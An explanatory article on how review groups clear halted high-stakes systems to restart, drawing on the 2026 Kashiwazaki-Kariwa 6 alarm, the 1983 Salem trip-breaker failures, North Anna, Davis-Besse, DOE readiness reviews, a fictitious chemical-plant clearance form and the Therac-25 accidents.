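# Multi-person sign-off for restarting automated high-stakes systems after a halt

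## What a restart clearance is and who gives it

A restart clearance is the recorded decision that a halted system may run again, with any conditions attached. A halt is a stop, automatic or ordered by people, after which the system may not run until someone permits it. Operators of reactors, radiotherapy machines, spacecraft, particle accelerators and stock exchanges face such decisions, and recently so do companies that train large AI models. Because a wrong decision can do serious harm, many of these organisations use a review group of named people or offices, which examines the evidence and then gives clearance, refuses it, or advises the person who decides.

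On 21 January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) started unit 6 of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, in Japan's Niigata Prefecture, after almost 14 years offline. Operators start this kind of reactor by withdrawing control rods, which suppress the chain reaction, from the core. The times below are from TEPCO's plant newsletter, *6号機の状況について（原子炉起動後の警報発生による計画停止）* (2026). The chain reaction became self-sustaining at 20:28, and at 00:28 the next day an alarm from one rod's motor control panel interrupted the withdrawal. At 05:16 staff replaced the panel's inverter, which sets the motor's speed, with a spare. They resumed the withdrawal, but the alarm returned at 08:03. At 15:30 the plant head decided to shut the reactor down.

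An official at Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) saw no safety issue in the malfunction, according to The Japan News' *TEPCO Shuts Down Restarted Reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant* (2026), but nobody yet knew why the alarm had sounded. Who may clear such a reactor to restart, and on what evidence?

### From halt to restart

The steps towards a restart decision are broadly similar across industries, though few organisations take all of them in the order below. Some of the detail comes from the US Department of Energy (DOE) order on starting and restarting its more hazardous nuclear facilities, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), which DOE reissued in August 2026.

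First the operator puts the system in a state where it can safely stay, forbids changes to it, and copies its records to a place where nobody can edit them. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, reaching a safe state took until 00:13 on 23 January, when staff had reinserted all the rods and confirmed that the chain reaction had ended. A freeze on changes is meant to prevent actions like the swap at 05:16 the day before, which altered the suspect equipment while the cause was still a guess. The withdrawal then resumed based on that guess.

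Investigators next rebuild the sequence of events, using logs as well as memory because operators can miss important events. In 1983 the operators of the Salem plant in New Jersey restarted a reactor without noticing that its automatic shutdown had just failed. TEPCO's summary of 29 January, *制御棒駆動機構 電動機制御盤の警報発生についての概要* (2026), places the first alarm at the point when 52 rods were fully out and another 26 were being withdrawn, at step 162 of 200. A useful sequence also includes events before the halt. On 14 January a routine test had set off the same kind of alarm on a different rod. Staff found a fault in that panel's inverter, replaced it, and saw no further trouble. World Nuclear News' *Tepco delays restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor* reports that three days later a different alarm failed to sound during a pre-start check because of a settings error. When the alarm of 22 January came,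 staff assumed it was the same fault as on 14 January and tried the same remedy.

The reviewers then compare the readings with two limits. The halt threshold is the measured condition that stops the system or requires people to stop it. The restart criterion is the condition that someone must show to hold before the system may run again. It may be stricter than the halt threshold, so a reading that has fallen back below that threshold may not be enough to permit a restart.

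On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake shook the two reactors at North Anna, Virginia, harder than their design anticipated. US rules require a plant to shut down when shaking exceeds a set level, the operating basis earthquake. The shaking ended almost at once, but under the same rule, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quoted in its correspondence on the plant, the owner, Dominion, still had to demonstrate before restarting that the features needed for safe operation had suffered no functional damage. The demonstration took 80 days. NRC staff asked Dominion dozens of detailed questions about buried pipes, fuel assemblies, pumps and diesel generators, and did their own inspections. A walk round the plant could not have been enough, since the international guidance that NRC staff drew on for their restart plan includes the possibility of hidden damage.

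Finding the cause can be the slowest step. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, engineers inspected the inverter, motor, cable and transformers one by one and found nothing wrong. They then assembled the whole chain in a factory and ran about 600 tests with different supply voltages, cable lengths, loads and temperatures, followed by about 900 simulations. TEPCO's *6号機 制御棒駆動機構 電動機制御盤の警報発生に関する調査結果ついて* (2026) reports that in rare cases the current in one of the motor's three supply wires rose slowly at start-up. The delay was within the normal range, but a detection function in the inverter registered it as a broken wire, and the drive stopped.

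A rare fault of this kind disappears for a while whatever anyone does, so its absence after a part is swapped is poor evidence that the part was the cause. If the fault appears in one motor start out of a hundred, a repair that did nothing will still be followed by twenty clean starts in a row about 82 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). If the search finds no cause, the record should state "cause unknown" in those words, because "we replaced the part and the alarm stopped" suggests a cause that may be wrong.

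Repair and testing come next. TEPCO switched off the detection function on every rod drive, and a review group has good reason to be suspicious of a remedy that disables the function that led to the halt. TEPCO argued that it had adopted the function, which came with new inverters in 2023, to make later fault-finding easier, not to protect the motor. Unit 7 did not have it, and neither did unit 6 before the upgrade. A separate alarm, which stops a drive when its rod fails to move for a set time, stayed in place, as did emergency insertion by water pressure. Staff also checked 770 modifications from the long shutdown for equipment that might fail in the same way, and cleared the three candidates they found.

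They then moved each rod drive on its own, one step out and back three times, and found no problem with the current. Many rods move together only in a real start-up, so they could not test that before restarting.

The review group meets once the evidence is assembled. DOE normally gives its own reviewers three weeks, with one for documents, one on site for interviews and demonstrations, and one for the report. They separate pre-start findings, which the operator must resolve before the system runs, from post-start findings, which need only an approved plan of correction. The team leader approves the report and each member concurs, and the report has a section for minority opinions. The order does not specify what happens if a member refuses to concur at all. An official then signs a memorandum authorising the restart. NRC did something similar at North Anna, where a separate letter recorded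 what Dominion had promised to do later, such as studying the fault behind the earthquake and permanently updating the seismic monitors.

The last step is to start slowly, with planned pauses and a way to stop again. TEPCO restarted unit 6 on 9 February. It planned to raise pressure, run the turbine, bring the generator to about half power, then shut down for an inspection before going to full power. The planned shutdown ran from 20 to 24 February. In mid-March the company took the unit offline again because of a damaged electrical conductor, according to World Nuclear News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 resumes commercial operation*. This delayed commercial operation, which TEPCO had scheduled for 18 March.

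### Groups that decide and groups that advise

The Japan News' *TEPCO to Restart Glitch-Hit Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor on Monday* (2026) reports that TEPCO announced the restart date itself, after investigating with a maker of the equipment, while the NRA kept the final confirmation before commercial operation. The NRA had approved the test run on 21 January, before the alarm. So TEPCO decided to resume testing, with an on-site inspector watching, and the NRA decided whether the tests had been good enough.

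A deciding group gives the clearance by its own vote, and if the vote fails, the system stays off. An advisory group reports to a single decider, who can in principle overrule it. DOE's readiness review is advisory. The team concludes whether the restart can proceed safely, and the approving official uses its report as a basis for the decision. With a single decider, everyone knows whose decision it was, but anyone who wants the system running has only one person to persuade. A deciding group is harder to pressure, but each member may feel that the responsibility lies with the others. An advisory group's influence depends largely on what the decider must do to overrule it. The group has some influence if the decider must give a written reason that outsiders will read.

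Who should approve a restart also depends on the kind of halt. Under DOE's order, a department authority must approve the restart if a department official shut the facility down for safety reasons. After a stop of more than 24 months, the contractor's own senior official can approve it. Resuming routine work after a short interruption needs no readiness review if approved procedures cover it. The side that ordered the stop seems to keep control of the restart, which is sensible.

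Five terms describe the rules under which either kind of group works.

- A *quorum* is the smallest number and mix of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. The licence condition that ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, applies to nuclear safety committees demands at least seven members, five of them present, including one who is independent of the licensee's operation.
- A *veto* is a rule under which one member's refusal blocks clearance. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's unit 7, some decisions need the chief reactor engineer's confirmation, which means that the engineer can block them or send them back, as TEPCO's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所７号炉 所長，原子炉主任技術者への報告等の行為について* (2020) explains.
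- *Separation of duties* is the rule that whoever built, runs or profits from the system may not alone approve its restart. DOE bars a contractor's reviewers from assessing facilities for which they have direct responsibility.
- An *independent check* is one that a person makes without seeing the first checker's result and, as far as possible, from different data. TEPCO brought in a second manufacturer to look for other causes, which counts if that firm worked without the first one's findings.
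- An *audit trail* is the protected record of what happened, what people examined, who decided, when and why. The newsletter's list of times, with the plant head named as the decider at 15:30, is the outline of one, and the raw logs would fill it in.

These rules have gaps. Only the plant head can approve a restart, although the chief reactor engineer can block it. DOE's separation of duties applies to the reviewers, but the contractor's senior official, who works for the company that runs the facility, approves some restarts.

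Independent checks are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one fault, such as a false display, misleads several reviewers at once. Early on 22 January, staff saw a disturbed output waveform from the inverter and concluded that the inverter was faulty, but later inspection found the inverters sound. Five reviewers looking at that same trace would probably have all reached the same wrong conclusion, so the value of a fifth vote depends on how often reviewers make the same mistake.

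### Why a restart differs from a first approval

Before a system first runs, its owner typically presents a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A halt is evidence that part of that argument may be false. TEPCO's new inverters had passed their factory tests in 2023, and reviewing those tests again would have revealed nothing about the alarm. Unlike the original reviewers, restart reviewers have data from a real failure, provided that nobody has overwritten it.

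Waiting to restart also costs more than waiting for the first start did, and the cost grows every hour. Running units 6 and 7 would raise TEPCO's earnings by an estimated 100 billion yen (633 million dollars) a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco prepares for restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa unit*. Split evenly between the two units, that is about 5.7 million yen (36,000 dollars) for each hour a unit is idle. Dominion spent more than 21 million dollars on inspections, testing and analysis alone, according to World Nuclear News' *Restart begins at North Anna*.

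The people who know the system best are its operators, engineers and suppliers, and most of them have reasons to want it running. But without them, the group would know too little about the system. DOE allows for this in its own reviews. The team leader must have no direct responsibility for the facility, while members must meet that rule only "to the maximum extent possible". Another option is to let the insiders present the evidence and answer questions without having a vote.

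Sometimes no restart procedure exists. Power Magazine recounted that no earthquake had ever shut down a US nuclear unit before North Anna, so Dominion had to develop a restart process and get the NRC's approval for it. Its reactors stood idle while it did so.

### A specimen clearance

The form below is for an invented chemical plant with a deciding group. All names and figures are fictitious.

| Entry | Text of the clearance |
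|---|---|
| Event | Harrow Point works, ammonia unit 2. Automatic stop on 14 March at 02:17, catalyst bed at 531 °C. |
| Evidence examined | Sealed copy of the controller log, 01:00 to 03:00; readings of three bed thermometers on separate cables and displays; maintenance file of the cooling valve; statements of two operators, interviewed separately. |
| Limits applied | Halt threshold: 525 °C. Restart criterion: cooling valve opens fully within 2 seconds in ten consecutive tests, and the three thermometers agree within 4 °C for 12 hours. Criterion met on 17 March at 09:40. |
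| Cause | Worn positioner; the valve took 6.4 seconds to open. A second workshop, not told of the first result, found the same wear. Unknown: why thermometer 2 read 9 °C low for 40 seconds before the stop. |
| Open items | Before restart: new positioner (done 16 March). After restart: inspect the same part on unit 1 by 31 March; explain thermometer 2 by 14 April. |
| Names and roles | Voting: I. Castellan, process safety (chair, holds a veto); R. Oduya, instruments; M. Lindqvist, operations, unit 5; P. Hale, safety manager of another site; T. Arbour, outside engineer. Not voting: S. Brandt, manager of unit 2, who presented the case. Quorum: four voting members, including Arbour. |
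| Votes | Four of five needed. For: Castellan, Lindqvist, Hale, Arbour. Against: Oduya, who would keep the unit down until someone explains thermometer 2. |
| Conditions | At most 60 per cent load for 48 hours, with the automatic stop lowered to 515 °C. One operator watches the bed temperatures, has no other task, and may stop the unit without asking. |
| Expiry | 21 March at 18:00 if the unit has not started. At once upon a new halt, a change to the controller software, or a gap of more than 5 °C between thermometers. |

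The expiry is probably the entry a hurried group would leave out, but a clearance needs one because its evidence becomes outdated. A valve that passed ten tests on 17 March may stick in April, and new software can undo the repair without anyone touching the valve. An open-ended clearance would also let the manager restart after a second halt on the authority of the first review.

Oduya lost the vote, but because of the objection, the document lists thermometer 2 as an open item with a date, and the clearance ends if the thermometers disagree.

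## Nuclear reactors after an automatic shutdown

Reactor operators call a rapid shutdown a trip. In the early 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that a typical American reactor tripped about ten times a year, so restarting was routine, and a plant's managers usually made the decision themselves. At Salem, a two-unit plant in New Jersey owned by Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), managers had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip before restarting. In February 1983 they restarted unit 1 without knowing that its automatic shutdown system had failed, and the system soon failed again. Much of the American practice on restarts developed in response to that mistake.

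### Two failures in three days

In a reactor like Salem's, electric power holds the control rods out of the core. The power runs through two circuit breakers, and if either one opens, the rods drop in. Each breaker has two devices that can open it. The undervoltage device has a coil that holds a latch while the coil has power. When the protection system cuts that power, the latch should release and a lever should push the breaker open. The shunt device opens the breaker when it receives power. At Salem, an automatic signal reached only the undervoltage devices, while the manual switch in the control room triggered both kinds.

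At 21:55 on 22 February, unit 1 was at 20 per cent power, and operators were moving its electrical supplies from one set of transformers to another. One supply failed, and the unit lost a coolant pump, the controls of its main feedwater pump and the normal lighting. The water level in the steam generators fell, and a minute later the protection system signalled for a trip, but neither breaker opened.

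At about the same moment, the supervisor, who had anticipated the need for a shutdown, ordered a manual trip. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back before using it. The shunt devices then opened the breakers, 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal. Amid the alarms and the trouble with the handle, nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed.

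Plant staff reviewed the event the next day, and that afternoon the assistant general manager approved the restart, convinced that they had understood and corrected the problems. At 00:21 on 25 February, with the reactor at 12 per cent power, the water in one steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled again, and again both breakers stayed closed. This time the operators had not already decided to trip the reactor, and they took about 25 seconds to do it by hand. They took roughly half an hour to realise that the protection system had failed.

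Technicians traced the failure to the undervoltage devices within about two hours. But PSE&G discovered the 22 February failure only on 26 February, when questions from the NRC led it to reread the old printout.

Neither failure did any harm, because the reactor was at low power and the operators acted quickly. The NRC also worked out what might have happened at full power with all the main feedwater lost. A manual trip within 30 seconds would still have been soon enough. If neither the reactor nor the turbine had tripped after about a minute and a half, the pressure could have passed 3,200 pounds per square inch (22 megapascals), above which the valves needed for emergency cooling might deform.

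### A log read for order and not for time

The plant's computer had printed a sequence-of-events list, with a line for each signal and each piece of equipment that changed state. The list showed the breakers opening after the automatic trip signal, as they would in a successful automatic trip. Staff checked this order but did not work out the time between the two events, which was more than three seconds. Anyone who knew that a healthy breaker opens in a fraction of a second could have seen from that gap that something other than the automatic signal had opened the breakers.

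The NRC noted in a later risk analysis that the investigation concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor by hand. Staff traced the cause from the failed electrical supply through the feedwater pump to the falling water level, and dealt with the faults they knew about. They accurately told the assistant general manager why the reactor had to shut down, but nobody had checked how it shut down.

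Senator Joseph Biden later asked whether the restart had been justified, one of fifteen questions he sent to NRC. NRC replied that in retrospect it was not, and blamed procedures that did not explicitly require anyone to examine the timing of events. One commissioner, John Ahearne, would have preferred to add that staff lacked proper training in using the printout. His version seems the more useful one, since an order to check the timing does little good if the person who gets it doesn't know how long a breaker takes. (A computer can compare such intervals with limits automatically, as one does after a beam dump at the Large Hadron Collider.)

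Unit 2's breakers had also failed earlier. In August 1982 one failed a routine test, and PSE&G blamed a coil and replaced it. On 6 January 1983 one stayed closed during a real trip and opened 25 minutes later, long after the other breaker had shut the reactor down. PSE&G now blamed dirt and corrosion, and maintenance staff cleaned and lubricated unit 1's breakers as well. A representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer, supervised the work, but nobody present knew about the lubrication advice that Westinghouse had issued in 1974. The work order described the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department never reviewed it. Unit 1's breakers passed their tests and worked in real trips on 20 February, but both failed two days later.

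Each of the earlier failures had its own explanation and repair. Two different explanations in five months for failures of the same type of device might have made a reviewer suspicious, but only if the reviewer had seen both reports. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, which summarises the follow-up work, one of the agency's offices later studied whether trend analysis could predict such events.

Biden also wanted to know how such an unlikely failure could happen twice in three days. NRC staff had estimated the chance that a reactor would fail to trip on demand at 3 in 100,000, or about one failure every 3,300 years at ten trips a year. If the two failures at Salem had been independent, the chance of both would have been about one in a billion (0.00003 squared).

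The two breakers did not fail independently, because they had the same design and the same history of neglect. The restart put the reactor back into service with the fault uncorrected. The NRC judged that counting the Salem failure would roughly double its general estimate. It also admitted that plants probably differ more than the estimate allows for. An average over all reactors is of little use for a reactor whose breakers have just failed. Nuclear analysts have developed formulas for estimating how often people who check each other's work fail together.

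### The rules after Salem

On 8 July 1983 the NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, to every company that operated a reactor, was building one or had applied for a licence. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable upset in which the reactor should shut down automatically but doesn't.

Three of its four parts concern equipment. Plants were to identify safety-critical components and keep the manufacturers' advice about them complete, test equipment after maintenance, and make the trip system more reliable. On reactors like Salem's, this included having an automatic signal operate the shunt device as well. The remaining part requires a post-trip review. Each plant needed procedures and recording equipment good enough for staff to understand fully, before restarting, why the reactor had shut down and how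 the safety equipment had responded. The NRC expected that some plants would have to change their event recorders or computers.

Operators had 120 days to report under oath how far they already complied and when they would complete the rest. They could decline to carry out an item if they gave a safety reason, and they could use a cost-benefit analysis to argue for an alternative.

According to NRC's record of a meeting on the findings of its Salem task force, W. Kerr asked how a second, different trip system would fix a failure that the task force had blamed on poor maintenance and management. Hardware will not make managers more careful, but a device that works on a different principle gives some protection while maintenance is still bad, as the shunt devices did on both nights. It also works whether or not a reviewer has spotted the problem.

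By the time of the letter, Salem had its own procedure, which the NRC had examined in March. Under it, two supervisors with senior operators' licences reviewed each trip. They recorded the state of the plant before the trip, the work in progress, the equipment out of service, any alarms that sounded unexpectedly or failed to sound, and the corrections needed before startup. They also attached the printouts and recorder charts and interviewed the people involved.

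The operations manager can authorise the restart if the cause of the shutdown is clear and all equipment worked as designed. If there is doubt about either, an investigation must go to the Station Operations Review Committee, the plant's onsite safety committee, before the reactor starts. After receiving the committee's recommendation, the general manager decides whether to authorise the restart.

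NRC staff asked why the general manager, who was responsible for the whole plant, did not authorise every restart. PSE&G replied that the general manager or a deputy would hear about each trip and could overrule the operations manager. This arrangement is probably good enough for a frequent and mostly harmless event, because a general manager who had to sign ten clearances a year would soon sign most of them on trust.

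However, the committee sees a case only if someone is in doubt. The staff had no doubts on 23 February, so even under the new rules the operations manager could have cleared the restart without the committee. A smaller provision might have changed the outcome. NRC staff asked for it because they thought the shift supervisors still did not understand the printouts well enough. PSE&G agreed that a supervisor from the instruments department, who knew how fast the equipment should respond, would personally read the printout after every trip and before every restart.

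### One trip, step by step

The NRC left plants some freedom in writing their procedures. Vermont Yankee, which had a different type of reactor, issued its own, *Post Trip Review* (1984), nine months after the letter. It is short enough to follow from beginning to end, with Salem's trip of 22 February as the example.

Once the plant is stable, the shift engineer and any free operators collect the computer printouts, the useful recorder charts and the observations of everyone involved. They can gather the observations through written statements, interviews or a meeting. Separate statements are better because people in a meeting tend to settle on one version. For Salem's trip, this step would have produced the same list of events as before, plus an operator's account of a handle that came off.

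The shift supervisor and shift engineer then put together a chronology and compare it with earlier trips and with similar events in the plant's safety analysis. They look for several kinds of abnormality, including events out of their usual order and equipment that responded badly to a control signal. A reviewer could have found Salem's breaker failure by checking the response to the signal, but not by checking the order of events, which was normal. The form makes this more likely because it has a separate space for the response of the reactor protection system. Still, a tired supervisor could write there that the reactor tripped on low water level, and everyone would probably believe it.

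The operations supervisor reviews the report next, and then the case has to meet three restart criteria:

- Staff have found and corrected the cause of the trip.
- The important safety equipment worked properly, or has passed tests after repair.
- The plant responded as expected, or staff have understood and corrected whatever was abnormal.

If someone had noticed the faulty breakers, Salem's trip would have failed the second criterion until staff had repaired and tested them. Otherwise, it would have appeared to meet all three criteria. A trip that fails goes to a Post Trip Committee, which considers the probable cause, the repairs and tests needed, any extra monitoring during startup, and the conditions for restart. Whether or not a trip meets the criteria, the plant manager receives a recommendation and makes the decision, and can give it by telephone.

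Generic Letter 83-28 calls for the cause of a trip to be fully understood before restart, but Vermont Yankee's procedure describes it as unrealistic to ignore spurious trips whose cause nobody can identify. The procedure allows the shift to recommend a restart with the cause unknown if the safety systems responded properly and the event did no physical damage and stayed within the limits of the plant's safety analysis. The shift must first consider any further reasonable step to find the cause or gather information, and the reviewers must be satisfied that the trip is reasonably unlikely to recur.

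That last condition is awkward because it is hard to estimate how likely an event is to recur without knowing its cause. But a rule against every unexplained restart would keep some sound reactors shut for a long time and tempt staff to record a cause they don't believe in. It is probably better to allow a restart with "cause unknown" on the record and extra monitoring. The safety of that restart would then depend almost entirely on correctly judging that the safety systems had responded properly, which Salem's reviewers failed to do.

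### Who sits on the committees

At Salem, unexplained trips went to the main onsite safety committee before the restart. At Vermont Yankee, the Post Trip Committee handled them, and the main onsite committee was expected to review each report at its next scheduled meeting, by which time the reactor might be running again.

*Post Trip Review* required a committee of at least two people, the operations superintendent and the operations supervisor, either of whom could send a substitute. The superintendent could bring in other departments as needed, but the procedure, unlike Britain's rule, did not require an independent member. At Vermont Yankee, the operations supervisor had already reviewed the shift's report, so the smallest permitted committee added only one new reader, who came from the department that had been running the reactor when it tripped.

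The main onsite committees usually had stricter rules, which American plants wrote into the technical specifications attached to their licences. A typical quorum was the chair or a deputy plus about half the members. The number of substitutes who could vote was limited, often to two, because a committee of substitutes could otherwise meet the quorum without any of the senior people whose judgement the rule was meant to secure. The committees also had to keep minutes and send copies to an offsite committee, whose members were further from the daily pressure to produce power.

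Vermont Yankee's seven-page form records who reviewed a trip, but it can miss the decision to restart. The shift supervisor, the shift engineer, the operations supervisor and the secretary of the onsite committee all sign it to indicate that they agree with its contents. A reviewer who disagrees can say so only in a general space for comments. The form has no line for the plant manager. If the manager cleared the restart by telephone, someone would have to record elsewhere who made the decision and when.

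NRC's inspectors had judged that Salem's onsite and offsite committees were properly constituted, met often and asked sensible questions. Salem also had an independent Safety Review Group to look for safety problems in general. Yet NRC's account of the restart on 23 February mentions only plant staff and the assistant general manager. After the failures, PSE&G promised to evaluate the Safety Review Group, and NRC particularly wanted to know what the group had done about the breaker problems of August and January. The new procedure also required another department to review every trip independently, but this review was meant to prevent future trips and did not have to take place before the restart.

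### When the regulator decides

After the second failure, the NRC asked PSE&G to bring unit 1 to a cold shutdown, and the decision to restart passed to the agency's commissioners. Their staff divided the work into short-term actions, which PSE&G had to finish before startup, and long-term ones, which could follow. The Department of Energy similarly divides findings into pre-start and post-start.

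PSE&G had to fit new undervoltage devices, clean the breaker room, correct the maintenance procedure, retrain the operators and make sure its list of safety equipment was correct for the most important systems. Westinghouse had operated each new device 25 times before delivery, and PSE&G operated it ten more times in the breaker. PSE&G had earlier proposed that a breaker whose device failed during testing would only have to complete a longer run of 40 or 50 trips. NRC staff had accepted this until their consultant read the proposal and called any failure during testing "wholly inappropriate". They then barred any device that failed even once from going into service.

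Even so, 35 clean trips are limited evidence against a rare fault, because a device that sticks once in a hundred operations would complete them all without sticking about 70 per cent of the time. NRC therefore also wanted measurements. Westinghouse had never specified how hard the undervoltage device must push, though it expected a new breaker to need no more than 31 ounces of force (about 880 grams). The consultant measured six of Salem's breakers. Five needed 28 to 30 ounces, but the sixth, one of the two main breakers on unit 1, needed 38. NRC made 31 ounces the limit and wanted to be told immediately if any device pushed with less than twice the force its breaker needed.

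PSE&G had to report such a result before correcting anything. Events after the second failure, on 25 February, show why that was sensible. Soon afterward, someone lubricated all but one of the failed devices, and the lubricated devices did not fail again. The remaining one was later damaged and unavailable for inspection. Investigators could examine worn surfaces and measure forces, but they could not reproduce the original failure in the lubricated devices.

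They listed possible causes, including dust, wear, corrosion and lack of lubricant, and thought wear from frequent use was the most probable. NRC was still willing to let the plant run with new devices, because all the likely causes took time to develop. This is a reasonable argument for restarting without a definite cause, but it holds only while the devices are new, which is why NRC also asked for regular tests and a replacement interval.

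The training was less convincing. PSE&G gave its operators a written examination on the revised emergency procedure, with a pass mark of 80 per cent. NRC staff looked at five papers and found that only one trainee had correctly listed all seven steps for tripping the reactor by hand. PSE&G had not made the others try again. Another trainee scored 93 on one paper and 73 on a second, and passed because PSE&G averaged the two. An average score is a poor criterion for restart when each part has to be adequate on its own. NRC required the operators to walk through the steps in the control room until they got them right.

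NRC staff finished their safety evaluation on 28 April, and the commissioners allowed the restart. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky did not share his colleagues' confidence that the underlying causes had been found and resolved. In a statement that NRC included in its reply to Biden, he objected that the documents for the restart decision had left out some of management's most important safety violations. NRC later included those violations in the papers proposing a fine of $850,000.

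If Gilinsky was right, the commissioners had approved the restart based on a milder account of PSE&G's management than the one they used to punish the company. Biden had asked for an assessment of the operators and managers before the restart, but the reply is dated 2 June, after the commissioners had made their decision.

### Longer shutdowns

Salem's staff evaluation took two months, but the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio stayed shut for two years. Its owner, FirstEnergy, stopped it for refuelling in February 2002, and in March workers found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away the steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure.

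No automatic system had stopped the reactor, because the leak was too small to cross a halt threshold. But people had seen parts of the evidence for years. At earlier refuellings staff found acid deposits on the lid and blamed leaks from fittings above it. Those fittings did sometimes leak, and as at Salem, the partly true explanation made it easier to stop looking. Rust-coloured particles also clogged the filters of air monitors in the containment building, and staff changed them more often. Late in 2001 the NRC considered ordering an early shutdown so that FirstEnergy could inspect the nozzles, but accepted a date in February instead.

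The NRC set up an oversight panel under Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for plants that are shut down with serious performance problems. The panel worked from a restart checklist and closed items after inspections. Replacing the lid was the simplest item on the checklist, which also covered other safety equipment, the programmes for finding and correcting faults, and how people at the plant worked and were managed. Such a checklist makes it harder to treat a repaired component as proof that the organisation has improved. The panel advised on the restart, and an NRC regional administrator approved it in March 2004.

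NRC formed another restart panel for Palisades, in Michigan, although there was no failure to explain. The plant had closed permanently in 2022, and Holtec had bought it to dismantle it but then decided to run it again. The plant's licence no longer allowed it to operate, and NRC had to establish that it again had the equipment, procedures and trained staff to do so. In August 2025, NRC let Palisades return to operating status, a step that came before starting the reactor.

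At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in 2026, Japan's regulator withheld its own decision until after the test run. TEPCO's wrong diagnosis there, similar to Salem's, came to light within three hours because the alarm returned. A trip breaker gives no such warning because it does nothing until it is needed, so a wrong clearance can go unnoticed until the next emergency. For that kind of fault, a check by the regulator after the restart would come too late, so the tests have to be done before it.

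## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine: back in service with no cause found

In March 1986 the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler stopped using its Therac-25 after a patient felt a burning shock during treatment. The manufacturer and an outside engineering firm tested the machine and found nothing wrong, so the centre put it back into service. Four days later the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

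Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, made the Therac-25. Clinics in the United States and Canada had eleven of the machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The main account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on regulators' files, lawsuits and letters. The journalist Barbara Wade Rose later interviewed several of the hospital physicists. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994) reports that Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, and that AECL complained that the 1993 article was inaccurate in places but declined to say where.

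### Software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. It treated shallow tumours with the electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the machine used the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, a concentrated beam would hit the patient.

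AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits against this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of that protection. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, but assigned a probability of 4 in a billion to the computer selecting the wrong mode, without justifying the figure.

### Two kinds of halt

When the software detected a fault, it could suspend or pause the treatment. A suspension required the operator to reset the whole machine, but after a pause the operator could press the "P" key, for "proceed", to resume treatment with the same settings. The machine allowed this five times before it suspended the treatment. With each press, one person in effect cleared the machine to restart, in a moment and based on what one screen showed.

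Many of the messages on the machine's screen consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Rose gives a lower figure for the clinic in Marietta, Georgia, of up to four error messages a day, but even that could mean a thousand in a working year. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her training had also left her with the impression that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

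It's hard to blame the operator. Someone who has cleared a thousand pauses without harming anyone has good evidence that the next one will be harmless too, and it nearly always will be. But dangerous pauses looked the same as harmless ones, so telling operators to be careful would probably not have worked for long. The manufacturer needed to reduce the number of harmless pauses or make dangerous ones impossible to clear with one key.

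In July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, paused during a treatment and displayed "no dose", and the operator pressed "P". This happened four times before the machine suspended the treatment. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. AECL later estimated that the patient whose treatment was suspended had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A normal single dose is around 200.

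Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau then told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment. AECL instead reduced the retry limit from five to three. That limit gives no protection if one retry can do serious harm, or if the harm happens before the first pause.

### Tyler, March and April 1986

On 21 March the Tyler operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most patients had X-ray treatment. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining entries and started the beam. The machine paused, and the screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose of 6 units out of 202. She pressed "P", and the machine stopped again with the same message.

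The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up when the second shot hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she found out only when he pounded on the door.

A doctor saw intense reddening but suspected only an electric shock. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, checked the machine's calibration and found it within specification. Nobody understood the machine's error message, and staff used the machine for the rest of the day. The patient died five months after the treatment. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second over an area about a centimetre across.

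The centre took the machine out of use the next day. Two AECL engineers spent a day testing it and could not produce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly explained that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Hager also recalled AECL staff telling him they knew of no other overexposures. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident and answered a letter from a hospital in Yakima, Washington, about another suspicious burn.

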